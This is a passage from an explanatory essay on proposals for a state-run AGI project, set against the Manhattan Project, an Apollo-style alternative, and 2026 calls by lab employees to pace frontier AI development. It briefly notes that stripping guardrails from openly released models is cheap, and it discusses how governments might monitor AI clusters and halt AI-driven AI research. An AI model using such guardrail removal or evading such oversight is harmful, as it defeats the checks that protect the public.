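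It is also unclear how anyone would know that the AGI project had succeeded, whereas nobody disputed that the atomic bomb worked. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, introduced GPT-6 Astra by welcoming people to the era of AGI, according to La Nación. If he was right, the United States had already acquired AGI without the national program the commissioners wanted. Few people consider the matter settled. The commission's definition sets a very high bar, and *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* (2026), a skeptical column in Hindustan Times, points out that the model could draw a jet engine but not build one.

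The atomic bomb had one use, and only governments wanted to buy it. AI is more like electricity because people build it into many other products, a comparison that Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* takes from the political scientist Michael Horowitz. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects nuclear models of regulation for the same reason. Gibbons explains that this makes the harm less direct. A president who launches missiles kills people within the hour, whereas a chief executive who releases a model may cause harm much later, through users the company has never heard of. Safeguards for launching a weapon don't help much with that kind of harm, and there is no nuclear equivalent of selling a product to the public.

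Secrecy would also be harder to achieve than it was for the original Manhattan Project. Physicists published the discovery of fission in 1939, but by 1940 American and British physicists were withholding important results, years before anyone had a bomb. The basic design behind today's language models has been public since 2017, and people around the world now build on it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), other countries can easily notice when someone moves reactors or centrifuges across a border, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it openly. Removing its guardrails is also cheap. A secret project could protect the newest methods, probably for only a few months, but not the knowledge the field already shares.

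The government started the bomb project, oversaw it and understood the science. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls this the most crucial fact about the project and describes AI as the polar opposite. The historian Adam Tooze made a related point in a Financial Times column, which the newspaper Al Bayan printed in Arabic. He called the Manhattan Project a model of state-run industrial policy, which the Trump administration dislikes in other settings, and said the main figures in AI are businessmen with huge conflicts of interest. When such people warn of catastrophe, listeners suspect that they want rules to protect their own position.

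The comparison has some use. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are scarce and hard to make, and Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to track them just as carefully. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, went through Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb to find out why its makers kept going despite the danger, and found their reasons eerily like those of people at AI labs today. He concluded that somebody will probably build superintelligence if it is possible.

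Tooze (2026) argues more broadly, in *Against historic normalization*, that we pick historical cases that ended tolerably, so the comparison comforts us without our noticing. People who invoke the Manhattan Project know that it worked and that the United States won the war, but they don't know how an AGI project would turn out.

### An Apollo program instead

Chessen and Martell instead propose a large public program modeled on Apollo. It would cost about as much as a new Manhattan Project, but civilians would run it in the open. Among other things, they want it to spread AI through schools and small businesses, pay for safety research and for technical approaches that companies neglect, build national datasets, and expand energy production.

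They make two arguments about strategy that the race's supporters tend to overlook. First, AI now depends on enormous construction projects, which China is extremely good at. It planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding electricity generation five times as fast as the United States, so a contest of scale might suit China better. Second, they blame nuclear power's slow growth in America on its association with bombs and radiation, and fear that a secret military AI project would make people distrust AI in the same way. The nuclear comparison is only partly convincing, because high costs and construction delays also held back reactors.

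Their plan overlaps with Genesis on data, energy and civilian science, though Genesis has far less money. The plan has so many aims that it would be hard to judge, a problem critics have also found with Genesis's long list of challenges. Other RAND researchers have tried to avoid choosing a strategy too early. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six types of national strategy and looks for steps that would make sense under any of them. RAND has also run exercises about an AGI crisis, including "Two Moonshots", which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the participants through the exercise, which is an inexpensive way to find out how unprepared a government is.

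### The calls to slow down in 2026

The commissioners assumed in their proposal that faster was better. By the summer of 2026, many of the people building AI were no longer sure. On July 28, 1,134 employees of the leading companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that the number later reached 1,224. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

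The signers wanted governments to have a brake ready in case they needed one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* makes clear that they weren't asking for a pause. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the government had already held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI that summer.

La Nación compares the letter to a petition that Leo Szilard and 69 other Manhattan Project scientists signed in July 1945, asking President Truman not to bomb cities without warning. Truman never saw the petition, and the government kept it secret until 1961, whereas the AI employees' letter was public immediately. The employees also wanted the government to restrain their own industry rather than itself, and some of their bosses supported them.

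A company may ask for this instead of simply slowing down because, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains, a lab would lose too much by slowing down alone. In an invented example, two labs each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both carry on. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each lab does better by carrying on whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, so both end up with 1. If the government takes 2 points from any lab that carries on, slowing down becomes the better choice in both cases, and each gets 3.

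The same trap exists between countries, but nobody can impose the penalty there, so the signers asked for an international effort. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had worried in June that governments wouldn't act in time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared politicians to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In September he called for pacing the frontier, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. The columnist in Hindustan Times thought the companies were only describing what fear of lawsuits already made them do.

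Some politicians wanted to go much further. On the day Brockman announced the era of AGI, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and pause AI development until a federal agency had written rules. They copied the penalties, up to 20 years in prison, from the law on unauthorized work on nuclear weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leaned against such measures. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that he said the labs must own the risks they create, but also that the United States would propose to China a shared warning system for AI incidents. The proposal was a small but real change from April 2025, when Harris and Harris had found no national security professional who took cooperation with China seriously.

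### One project, two uses

A state AGI project could give the signers the means to slow development that they wanted, even though it sounds like the opposite of what they asked for. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of the next one and nine months ahead of the best in China. If it stops to investigate a dangerous fault, it loses its lead at home after two months. If the government had merged the American companies, the combined project could stop for almost nine months and still be ahead. The merger wouldn't lengthen the lead over China, but it would let the project use that lead to work on safety. If Chinese spies could copy the models, most of the nine months would disappear.

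A large project would also be easier for other countries to monitor. The electricity use that makes a superintelligence cluster a target would help inspectors find it, which matters for any agreement to limit such clusters. But inspectors would also need to know what the chips inside were doing, which is harder, and Harris and Harris thought tamper-proof monitoring was still years away.

Much depends on how the project is set up. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safety features for a government-run project, meant to leave its leaders free to pause or abandon the race. Harris and Harris also want the United States to have "the choice not to build superintelligence at all" if it seems impossible to control. They think this would require good intelligence about Chinese progress, because no president would stop without knowing how close China was.

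The Manhattan Project gives some reason to doubt that a project built to win would choose to stop. Its leaders continued after they learned that Germany had no bomb, and after Germany surrendered. By then the project had a huge workforce and a new purpose, the war with Japan. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left on moral grounds before the project ended. Contractors, investors and members of Congress with plants in their districts would all have reasons to keep an AGI project going.

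The commission's version includes no way to slow or stop development. Its multiyear contracts and priority ratings would go to several companies that would still compete, so all of them would speed up and none could safely stop. The government already has some power to hold back a finished model, and used it in June 2026, but the signers were worried about AI doing AI research inside the companies before any release. To slow that research, officials would need to see the work as it happens and be able to order every major lab to stop at once. A licensing law or a merged state project could give them those powers, but contracts meant to speed up development could not.
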